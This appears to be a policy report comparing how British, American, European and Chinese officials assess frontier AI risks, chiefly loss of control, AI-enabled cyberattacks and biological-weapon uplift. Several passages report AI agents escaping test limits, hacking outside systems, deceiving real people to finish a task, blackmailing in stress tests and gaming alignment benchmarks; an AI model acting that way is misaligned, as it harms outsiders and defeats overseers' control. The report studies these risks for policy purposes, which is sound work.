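Governments also disagree about what counts as harm. The EU lists large-scale manipulation among its severe risks, and CSIS notes that the EU's rules also cover violations of rights and damage to the environment, which the American state bills leave out. The US Action Plan, by contrast, tells NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risks. The National Security Strategy still includes foreign influence operations among the threats to the country, but the administration objects to a government deciding at home which statements are false.

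The sharpest conflict is over the political content of Chinese models' answers. Chinese developers must show that their models uphold core socialist values. The White House asked CAISI to check the same models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. An answer that helps a model pass assessment in Beijing could count against it in Washington, and no common definition of safety would resolve that conflict.

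The US and Chinese governments disagree less about open-weight models than their documents suggest. The White House promotes these models, and the Chinese government has generally supported them too, although Framework 2.0 contains China's first authoritative warning about them. Neither government proposes to stop the release of open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer find the framework's remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

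### The short list of severe risks

The evidence that governments agree is strongest for the worst outcomes. GCSP's article, which draws on a report by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, finds that the major powers share four concerns: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion and manipulation, and autonomous systems that operators can't predict or control. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

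These are nearly the same four risks as in the EU's Code, and Framework 2.0 also covers weapons and loss of control. There is some agreement on scale too. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, a threshold they consider consistent with both Californian law and the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters.

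Governments agree most on cyberattacks and weapons, which the Action Plan also covers. They agree less on manipulation because of the dispute over misinformation. Loss of control falls in between. CSIS found it in most of the state bills, but even the GCSP article calls it the most debated of the four. The think tank behind the article's main source wants an international agreement limited to these four risks, so it has a reason to stress what governments have in common.

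Governments can list the same threats and still prioritize them differently. Two governments could both include bioweapons and loss of control, while one spends nearly its whole budget on bioweapons and the other splits its budget evenly. The lists show which dangers officials are willing to discuss, which may be enough for a narrow agreement on terrorism, but they show little about what either government would give up to prevent the other risks.

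### Whether exposure explains the differences

Countries might rank threats differently because AI endangers them in different ways. A country with frontier developers could have its models stolen or suffer an accident inside a laboratory. A country that buys its AI abroad could lose access to it. The same cyberattack does more damage where hospitals and power grids are fragile. If these differences explain the strategies, governments facing similar dangers should have similar priorities.

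Dependence on foreign models fits this prediction fairly well. India and African countries mostly use frontier AI built by others, and their policies emphasize access and development. The worry about access is reasonable. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A hospital abroad that had built its systems around one of them would have had trouble operating those systems, a risk that tests for bioweapons don't measure.

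Whether a country hosts frontier developers explains much less. The EU's Code gives loss of control, such as a system escaping from a laboratory, a clearer place than US federal strategy does, even though the leading developers are in the United States and Europe has far fewer. Comparing California with the federal government gives stronger evidence. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its law on frontier AI covers models that evade their developer's control. Federal strategists are responsible for the same companies but put the race with China first. Hosting the companies can't explain that difference, although the division of work may explain part of it, since export controls and defence are federal matters.

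The usual explanation for African governments' AI priorities is weak infrastructure and a lack of money. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman, has argued that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity. A government that can't provide reliable power may reasonably leave the risk of rogue AI to others. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this argument but object that disinformation and job losses are already happening, so safety shouldn't be postponed. They also think that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize.

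Their ratings are another reason to doubt that money explains how much attention countries pay to safety. Egypt is considerably richer per person than Rwanda or Ethiopia, but its strategy scored low on safety, while theirs scored medium-high. The ratings cover only 13 countries, so this is no more than a hint, and a strategy costs little to write.

Exposure also can't explain why countries rank dangers differently when those dangers would reach everyone. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus would spread to countries that have never trained a model, and would probably do the most harm where hospitals are weakest. Governments differ more in their power to prevent one. Zambia can't make an American company test its models, so a long chapter on loss of control in its strategy would change little, while a data protection law might help its citizens. The EU can set conditions for selling to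 its large market, and its Code consists of such conditions. China can require registration before release, and does so for content.

The American federal government fits this pattern least. It has more power over the leading developers than any other government, but the White House's June 2026 order made testing before release voluntary.

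## Official conclusions about loss of control

British officials have published views on loss of control since 2023, and their tone has changed a great deal. In October 2023, the government's science advisers reported that many experts thought an existential threat from AI highly unlikely. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. New evidence explains part of the change, but officials were also using "loss of control" for events of very different severity.

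### From 2023 to 2025

The Government Office for Science consulted over 50 experts between April and September 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* summarises their views and includes a note that it isn't government policy. The paper found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, but added that many experts saw this as highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, AI systems would have to outpace mitigations, gain control over critical systems and stop people from switching them off.

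"Highly unlikely" is hard to turn into a number. On the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, it means 10–20%. But The Journal (2023) quotes the paper as also describing "very low likelihood and few plausible routes", and hardly anyone would describe a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe that way. The phrase summarises the experts' views rather than giving the government's own estimate.

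The experts were also looking at much weaker systems. The paper describes AutoGPT, an early AI agent, as frequently getting stuck in a loop. It also warns that risky capabilities could outpace mitigations if they developed quickly or unexpectedly, and that warning is less dated.

Ministers and officials were reassuring at the time. The Independent's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told people they didn't need to lose sleep over the risk. *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a government discussion paper that called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Some critics still thought the government gave future risks too much weight. TechRound quotes one of them, the technology specialist Rachel Coldicutt, who saw a gap between "the political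 position and the actual technical one", with the government's papers more restrained than its politicians.

By 2025, more parts of the government were warning about loss of control. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*). In October, according to a House of Lords Library briefing, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, included AI systems that may evade human control among potential future threats. He said he wasn't forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. In December, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that many experts took loss of control seriously.

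Narayan's statement is compatible with the 2023 paper, since an expert can take a catastrophe seriously and still think it highly unlikely. The same month, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model in UK AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but this was out of date within eight months.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

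The institute's directors described their concerns to Burnham in a four-page letter (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham read their main conclusion aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs (The Straits Times (2026), in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise it if development continues "on the current course". They added that this could cause significant harm.

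Their other statements were firmer. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also judged that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months".

In the main conclusion, "highly uncertain" indicates low confidence, but "could" gives no odds and "on the current course" sets no deadline, so an intelligence analyst would find it incomplete. A minister can't tell whether the directors meant a 5% or a 50% chance. The conclusion is still a much stronger warning than anything in the 2023 paper, because it describes a danger on the path that AI development is already following.

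Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
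- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it

The press release had fewer qualifications than the AI Security Institute's own publications. On the day of the hearing, the institute also published its *Technical primer*, an introduction to the use of AI in AI research that contains some of the caveats in the table.

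| Subject | AI Security Institute | Prime Minister's Office |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "Highly uncertain" | No equivalent |
| Self-improvement | Closer in recent months, but progress could slow down as well as speed up | "It looks like we could be approaching" development with little or no human role |
| People's role today | They still set research priorities and judge results | No equivalent |
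| The danger | Capabilities could outpace oversight | The world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |

Burnham left "could" out of his own warning about the tipping point, although the press release kept it when describing what he had learned. A tipping point also suggests a threshold beyond which change is hard to stop, whereas the directors' main conclusion compares two speeds. Oversight could fall behind gradually, without a single moment when people lost control.

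Burnham was open about the uncertainty. He read out "highly uncertain", had the letter published, and told the committee that the outlook wasn't "all doom". He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so his stronger wording may partly reflect what they told him. But anyone who read only the press release would think the institute was more confident than it was. As in 2023, the politicians went further than the government's technical experts.

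Burnham's language had changed quickly too. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that he acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI in an earlier Commons exchange. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had just put the risk of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

### Three meanings of loss of control

In its mildest sense, loss of control means that an agent exceeds its task. It might read files it has no permission to use, but its operator can still switch it off. In a more serious case, an AI system keeps acting after its operator tries to stop it and does real damage before people contain it. In the most extreme sense, the loss is permanent, and nobody can stop the systems or regain authority over them.

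Many definitions don't separate the last two. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which control may be hard or impossible to regain, and plans for both cases. Containing a system and neutralising the threat only makes sense if people can still regain control, while stronger infrastructure and institutions are meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

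How bad an incident gets also depends on where people use the AI system. The same faulty agent might delete a few files on a test computer but cut off a city's power if it ran the grid. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on a system's setting for this reason, and because researchers don't yet understand well how a system's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control.

Officials who agree on the probabilities can still seem to disagree about loss of control if they define it differently. To use invented numbers, suppose agents exceed their tasks in some consequential way 400 times a year, and one case in 2,000 does serious damage before people contain it. The expected number of damaging cases is 0.2 a year, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. If one damaging case in 100 became permanent, the yearly chance of permanent loss of control would be about 0.2%.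 On the British yardstick, officials could call loss of control "almost certain" if they meant agents exceeding their tasks, "highly unlikely" if they meant serious damage, or "a remote chance" if they meant permanent loss.

Several British statements become easier to reconcile once their meanings are clear.

| Statement | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Many experts think an existential threat highly unlikely (2023) | Permanent loss |
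| No harmful or spontaneous behaviour in UK AISI's tests (December 2025) | Exceeding the task |
| Agents have taken consequential actions their operators didn't intend (September 2026) | Exceeding the task |
| The government is preparing for serious incidents with agents (October 2026) | Damage that people can contain |
| Humans must always retain control (November 2026) | Any of the three, but mainly permanent loss |

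Only the statements from December 2025 and September 2026 clearly conflict, and the incidents of summer 2026 explain why. Someone who in 2023 thought permanent loss of control was highly unlikely could support the preparations of October 2026 without changing their mind.

The government had advice on this problem before the summer of 2026, in a study of emergency plans for loss of control that it commissioned from RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). According to the Lords Library, one of the study's main recommendations was for governments, developers and others to agree on a clear definition and on criteria for detecting an incident. Sixteen months later, "control" in Burnham's announcement could still mean control over a misbehaving agent or over the future of humanity.

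Some disagreements remain even when everyone uses the same definition. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, though he doesn't claim precision. He knew UK AISI's work well, having been its chief scientist. No change of definition would reconcile his estimate with "very low likelihood". The two judgements are three years apart, but as late as January 2026 the Lords Library reported that experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control would become a significant risk.

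### AI's growing part in AI research

The strongest new argument in the institute's letter is that using AI to do AI research could make progress too fast for people to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Better AI can do more research, which can produce better AI. The *Technical primer* reports that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas.

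Suppose it takes six months to build and test safeguards for a new generation of models. If a new generation arrives every year, the safeguards are ready halfway through its life. If AI research speeds up and a generation lasts only four months, the safeguards are finished two months after the generation they were built for has been replaced. This can happen even if the models don't resist control. Oversight could catch up if AI sped up safety research as much as the rest of AI research.

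Some evidence suggests that research has become faster. An OpenAI employee said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, although people still direct the experiments (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously had in two (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that figure.

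These findings support the claim that AI research is speeding up. They are weaker evidence about whether oversight will fail, because that also depends on how quickly safety methods improve.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) says that in July, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the letter, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) mentions similar cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta hacked outside systems during tests.

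UK AISI then disclosed an incident in its own cyber tests, in which Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations", according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in permissive tests that involved real external systems. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to trick people outside the test into accepting harmful software, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

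The agents exceeded their task, which is the mildest of the three meanings of loss of control. According to Alspach, the agent used deception to achieve its objective in the test, which is very different from trying to escape human control permanently. The institute was running hacking tests with loose restrictions, so the 19 actions are a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would act similarly.

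The incident is still strong evidence that models will sometimes deceive real people to complete a task. Before the summer, an official could have argued that this only happened in invented situations. The agents acted against outsiders while a specialist government body was testing them, which makes it harder to assume that ordinary companies would keep better control. In October, the AI Security Institute said that it had changed how it secures its evaluations and that work remained.

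The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades such warning signs. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The August incident fits neither description well because it began in a test but reached people outside it. But Level 2 also applies when several research findings point to the same problem, so the similar cases at different developers would probably qualify.

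Later tests suggest that the problem persisted in the next models. In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through shared software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks took place in simulations, so they harmed nobody, but critics could also object that the test was artificial.

### Reasons for doubt, and the replies

Sceptics can point out that no AI system has permanently escaped human control. The Lords Library reported that experts agreed current systems couldn't undermine human control. The incidents since then don't refute this, because people noticed them and the companies and the institute went on operating as before. An agent that breaks the rules of a test may not be a step towards the end of human control.

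The reply is that precedents are a poor guide when the systems keep changing. In 2023, no AI agent had hacked an outside company on its own initiative either. If permanent loss of control is possible, waiting for a precedent would mean waiting until it was too late. This argument justifies preparing for loss of control but gives no reason to think it is likely.

Another objection is that tests of misbehaviour are contrived. The Lords Library mentions a study in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail, but the company was hypothetical and the researchers had set out to stress the models. Hacking tests have a similar flaw, because a model asked to attack things may simply attack too much. The August incident partly answers this objection, since the victims were real, but finding out how agents behave in ordinary work would answer it better.

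Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Weak evidence could lead a sceptic to conclude that the alarm has no solid basis, but it led the institute's directors to warn that nobody can show current safeguards will be adequate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should have to prove their case, the people who want to build more powerful systems or the people who want to stop them.

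Sceptics also doubt the steps that lead from a misbehaving agent to a catastrophe. In the 2023 paper, a catastrophe requires AI to outpace mitigations, control critical systems and prevent people from switching it off. If each of these had an independent 20% chance, the combined chance would be 0.8%. But a system that could outpace mitigations would probably be better at the other two as well. If the first had a 20% chance and each of the others then had a 60% chance, the combined chance would be 7.2%, nine times as high. Without evidence about how the steps depend on each other, a reasonable person could defend either figure.

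Passive loss of control makes some of these steps, including escape, unnecessary. As the Lords Library explains, people might stop exercising proper oversight because AI decisions are too complex or too fast, because they trust automated systems too much, or because competitors have already handed over the work. The institute's concern about AI research is similar, since companies are delegating that work voluntarily. Passive loss of control also helps to explain how officials could move from "few plausible routes" in 2023 to a serious warning in 2026 without having found a new way for AI to seize power.

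Critics of the idea of recursive self-improvement include Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and Salvaggio, who calls the idea speculative and questions what "self" refers to. If people choose the goals and judge the results, it may be more accurate to say that a company is using a new tool to improve its product. Salvaggio also notes that METR has close ties to the industry, and that Anthropic had a reason to welcome talk of rapid progress because it was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

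A more technical objection is that the slowest part of research limits the whole. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − a) + a/k].

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the speed of research, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. That half would include waiting for chips or for a training run to finish.

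But if AI's share of the work rises to 90%, the same tenfold speed makes research about 5.3 times as fast, and the upper limit on the speedup rises from 2 times to 10 times. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how soon AI will take over the remaining work, or whether it can. The *Technical primer* leaves that question open, which is a good reason for the directors to say "highly uncertain".

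### Agreement on the danger, but not on the remedy

Burnham wants people to be able to step in, developers to report incidents, and independent experts to check the companies' work. His guardrails don't include a limit on the speed of AI development. Others who share his concern want to go further. Irving thinks it is time to pause AI development. After heads of state issued a joint *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September, Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

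The choice depends on whether oversight can catch up while research continues at its present speed. Faster reporting would help if the main problem is that companies hide incidents, but if safeguards always arrive after the next model, governments would mostly learn from it how far behind they were. The directors' warning about "the current course" suggests something has to change, but the four guardrails could be met without slowing anything down.

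The new Budget money also covers much more than loss of control. The government added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't say how much will go to each.

### The American and Chinese positions

American federal documents describe loss of control in milder terms. The intelligence agencies' March 2026 assessment mentions it without estimating its likelihood, and the White House's August strategy refers more generally to new threats from AGI.

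Some of the contrast is due to timing, since the intelligence agencies wrote before the summer's incidents and the British directors wrote after them. Timing can't explain the August strategy, which appeared after the first incidents were public. Most of the companies involved are in the United States, and the American government has the most direct access to them, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain its milder language. Its belief that falling behind China would be more dangerous is a better explanation.

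China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is closer to Britain's position in some ways. Its circuit breakers and "one-click control" suit an incident that people can still contain. The commentary on the Chinese regulator's website about humanity's long-term survival fits a permanent loss of control, but the framework, like the British directors, gives no probability for such a loss.

All three governments could therefore fairly easily support a compact that stated only that humans must retain control. Burnham's demand for independent checks is harder to accept, because American policy leaves testing before release voluntary, and a Chinese developer that let foreign experts inspect its best model would be showing it to a rival.

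## Official conclusions about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are both dangers from people who misuse AI, so officials can assess them without deciding whether AI systems might escape control. The two differ mainly in how much evidence is available. Criminals attack computers every day, and victims, security companies and agencies can study the attacks. Hardly anyone attempts a biological attack, and governments classify some of what they know about the people who might. If evidence makes officials agree, they should agree more about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, and their views on cyberattacks should converge as incidents accumulate.

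### First reactions to Claude Mythos

American financial officials responded to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without waiting for an institute's test results. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders to make sure banks were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bessent later called the model "a step change" and expected other companies to follow, as Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account* reports.

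UK AISI reached a narrower conclusion. It found that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended company network once it had access, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Large banks are usually much better defended than the simulated company, so the test provided little evidence about the organisations Bessent was most worried about. He may still have been right to warn them, since banks have to act before there is proof that a model can break in.

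Two British letters described the same test differently. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) told business leaders on 15 April that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Six days later, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), a letter from the communications regulator Ofcom to operators of essential services, called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Both descriptions have some basis in the results, since AISI reported "continued improvement" on the small hacking challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulated networks.

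Black also wrote of "a clear escalation in capability", and the two letters gave nearly the same advice despite their different adverbs. Both referred readers to guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The ministers said companies should protect themselves against AI-enabled attacks with the same basic measures they already needed against ordinary ones, such as updating software and keeping backups.

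The ministers simplified the trend, however. They wrote in their letter that the institute assessed "frontier model capabilities" to be doubling every four months. The institute's published estimate from February was 4.7 months, and it applied only to the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Doubling every four months gives an eightfold increase in a year, compared with nearly sixfold at the published rate. The institute may have given ministers a newer figure privately, and later models did exceed its published trend. But a business leader who read only the letter would think the institute had measured AI progress in general.

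The American response was less coordinated. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks and power plants, had no access to Mythos. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the agency couldn't use it to look for weaknesses itself. Anthropic had given the model to more than 40 organisations, including the National Security Agency, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. The Defense Department, which oversees the National Security Agency, had meanwhile declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

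*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. With so few attempts, that increase could be luck, but luck can't easily explain why the newer version also completed the simulated industrial attack that no earlier model had finished.

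### The NCSC's two-year warning

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Earlier official warnings had given longer timelines, so this one left organisations much less time to prepare.

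The NCSC was more specific in its annual review of 3 November. It judged that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. On the British yardstick, "highly likely" means a probability of 80–90%. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, had the headline "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which leaves out the probability and the type of attack.

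The NCSC's much higher figure is compatible with the 5–25% chance that the risk register gives each of its new cyber scenarios over two years, because an attack can involve AI-powered malware and infrastructure without causing an emergency. If such attacks occur independently, an 85% chance of at least one implies an average of about 1.9 over the two years. If one in ten were severe enough for the register, the average would fall to 0.19, and the chance of at least one severe attack would be about 17%.

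The warning is also hard to compare with the NCSC's own May 2025 assessment, which gave a 40–50% chance that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences fell behind. The warning concerns a different event, a single ransomware attack, and covers a longer period, to 2028. The change from "realistic possibility" to "highly likely" therefore doesn't measure how far the analysts changed their minds.

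In 2025, the NCSC was "almost certain" that AI would make parts of cyber intrusion more effective. The summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says only that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers. The evidence had become stronger in the meantime, so the NCSC probably chose a looser phrase and didn't intend to lower the probability.

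Officials based the November warning partly on the number of weaknesses people were finding in software. Martin said that in one month developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The British government had also tried frontier models on its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems. Experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such weaknesses, but the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

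### More attacks, but no new weaknesses

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The annual review, which seems to contradict this, covers the year to 31 August, so the two statements probably describe different periods.

The attackers were using software that security professionals had designed to test defences, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC wrote that these tools gave typical attackers no new capability and exploited no new weaknesses, but still provided "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent if uplift includes speed and cost. An AI agent can try to break into many systems for very little money, even if it can't break into any that a human attacker couldn't.

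The tools are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The NCSC thinks basic security measures could prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, which supports the advice ministers gave in April, before the rise began.

American and European officials were seeing similar attacks. Martin writes that Artex, one of these tools, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and that the FBI warned of its use by criminals and state-sponsored groups. This is better evidence of agreement than several governments repeating one test result, because each agency had reason to study its own incidents.

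Even within the NCSC, officials gave different impressions of whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The annual review says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems and can change them. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that AI would probably help attackers more, at least in the short term. Both can be right if defenders have the better position but adopt AI more slowly. The review also says that the defenders' advantage "is not a given". Chismon's warning is more relevant to a company deciding what to buy this year.

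### The attack on the work and pensions department

On 26 November, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state pensions and most working-age benefits. The government took online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. Four days later, Prime Minister Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI. Later in the same answer, he went further, saying the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled the attack (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

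Downing Street was more cautious the same day, saying the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI. The government hasn't named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. Burnham didn't say whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself.

An attack's speed is stronger evidence of AI if attacks without AI are usually slower. Suppose half of all attacks on departments involve AI, and 80% of those are as fast as this one. If only 20% of the other attacks are that fast, the chance that AI was involved is 80%. If ordinary automated tools let half of the other attacks move that fast, the chance falls to about 62%. Either figure would justify "suggested", but "confirming" requires stronger evidence, such as records of an AI agent's work. Officials may have such evidence but be keeping it secret during the investigation.

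According to The Straits Times, Burnham made a broader claim at the same hearing, that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. That would be a very large increase, because the NCSC had already seen a marked rise in September. For example, if agencies had counted 10 such attacks a month from May to August, 20 in September and 40 in October, the claim would require more than 100 in November.

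The claim could be true, since AI agents make it easier to attack many organisations at once. But part of the increase could come from better detection. Once agencies know what an AI agent's activity looks like and ask victims to report it, they will classify more attacks as AI-assisted even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. The claim was reported without monthly counts or a definition of "AI-assisted", so it is weak evidence of the size of the increase, though the direction is consistent with the NCSC's assessment.

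The attack doesn't confirm the NCSC's forecast for 2028 either. That forecast was about ransomware, and the government hasn't said that ransomware was involved.

### How far the cyber assessments converged

On 1 December, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its most secure simulated network. The NCSC responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, using almost the same phrase as Bessent had in the spring. The agreement between the two British bodies is unsurprising, because the NCSC had helped review the network's security design.

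The test still left a lot unknown. Zorz reports that the network had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on, and that its software lacked the latest security updates. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing to succeed. Even if real networks are harder to break into, an attacker could afford hundreds of failures at that price.

By December, AISI, the NCSC, ministers and the Five Eyes all expected AI to make cyberattacks faster or easier to carry out on a large scale. The British bodies also agreed that basic security measures were still worth taking. They had not settled how much damage the attacks would do, how much AI had contributed to particular incidents, or how long attackers would keep their advantage.

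Much of this agreement came before the incidents. Ministers had described the threat and recommended basic measures in April, when the main public evidence was a laboratory test. The autumn attacks strengthened the agreement by showing that real attackers were using AI in roughly the way officials had expected. Discussion then moved from whether attackers would use AI to how much they were using it.

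However, the evidence is weaker than the number of warnings suggests. Kendall, Jarvis and Black all relied on the same AISI test, so their letters don't independently support its findings. The FBI's warning and the NCSC's reports of incidents add more evidence than the letters do, because they describe attacks outside the laboratory.

### What governments conclude about biological weapons

Officials have no comparable series of incidents for biological weapons. They still agree that AI could help someone make one, but some say more than others about whom it would help.

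| Body | Published conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models help non-experts write workable laboratory protocols | How often the same people could complete the work |
| White House | Frontier models may pose new biological risks | How likely an attack is, and by whom |
| US intelligence agencies | Advances in biology could affect weapons threats; AI isn't mentioned in that section | Whether AI changes the threat |
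| European Union | Developers must treat biological attacks as a severe risk | How much uplift a given model provides |
| China | Terrorists could use AI to learn about biological weapons | How much the knowledge would help them |

UK AISI comes closest to answering how much uplift AI gives non-experts, because it has measured that uplift. The American centre's draft guidance on measuring uplift could make later findings easier to compare, but it doesn't assess how dangerous current models are.

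The EU's Code of Practice ties developers' duties to what their models can do, so regulators can ask a company for precautions even when nobody has shown that novices would succeed in a laboratory. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 also treats the risk as serious without measuring how much AI helps novices.

The two American positions differ more in emphasis than in substance. An analyst who thinks states with skilled scientists are the main biological threat could leave out the help AI gives amateurs without believing that it gives them none.

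### Three measures of uplift to novices

In early 2024, separate studies by RAND and OpenAI found that people gained no statistically significant benefit from using the models of that time. More recent studies found large benefits for tasks done on computers but no clear benefit for laboratory work.

Their published results are easier to compare as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the ratio divides the odds for people who had a model by the odds for people who didn't. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

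| Study | Task | Success with and without a model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Write a workable protocol | Only the ratio is available | 4.7 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* (2026) | Computer-based biology tasks | About 17% and 5% | About 3.9 |
| Hong and colleagues (2026) | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 4 of 77 and 5 of 76 | About 0.8 |

Nine successes are far too few to show that models reduce a novice's chances in the laboratory, even though the result points slightly in that direction. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 3, so the models could have made success much less likely or tripled the odds. The trial's pooled estimate, that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, is also compatible with no benefit.

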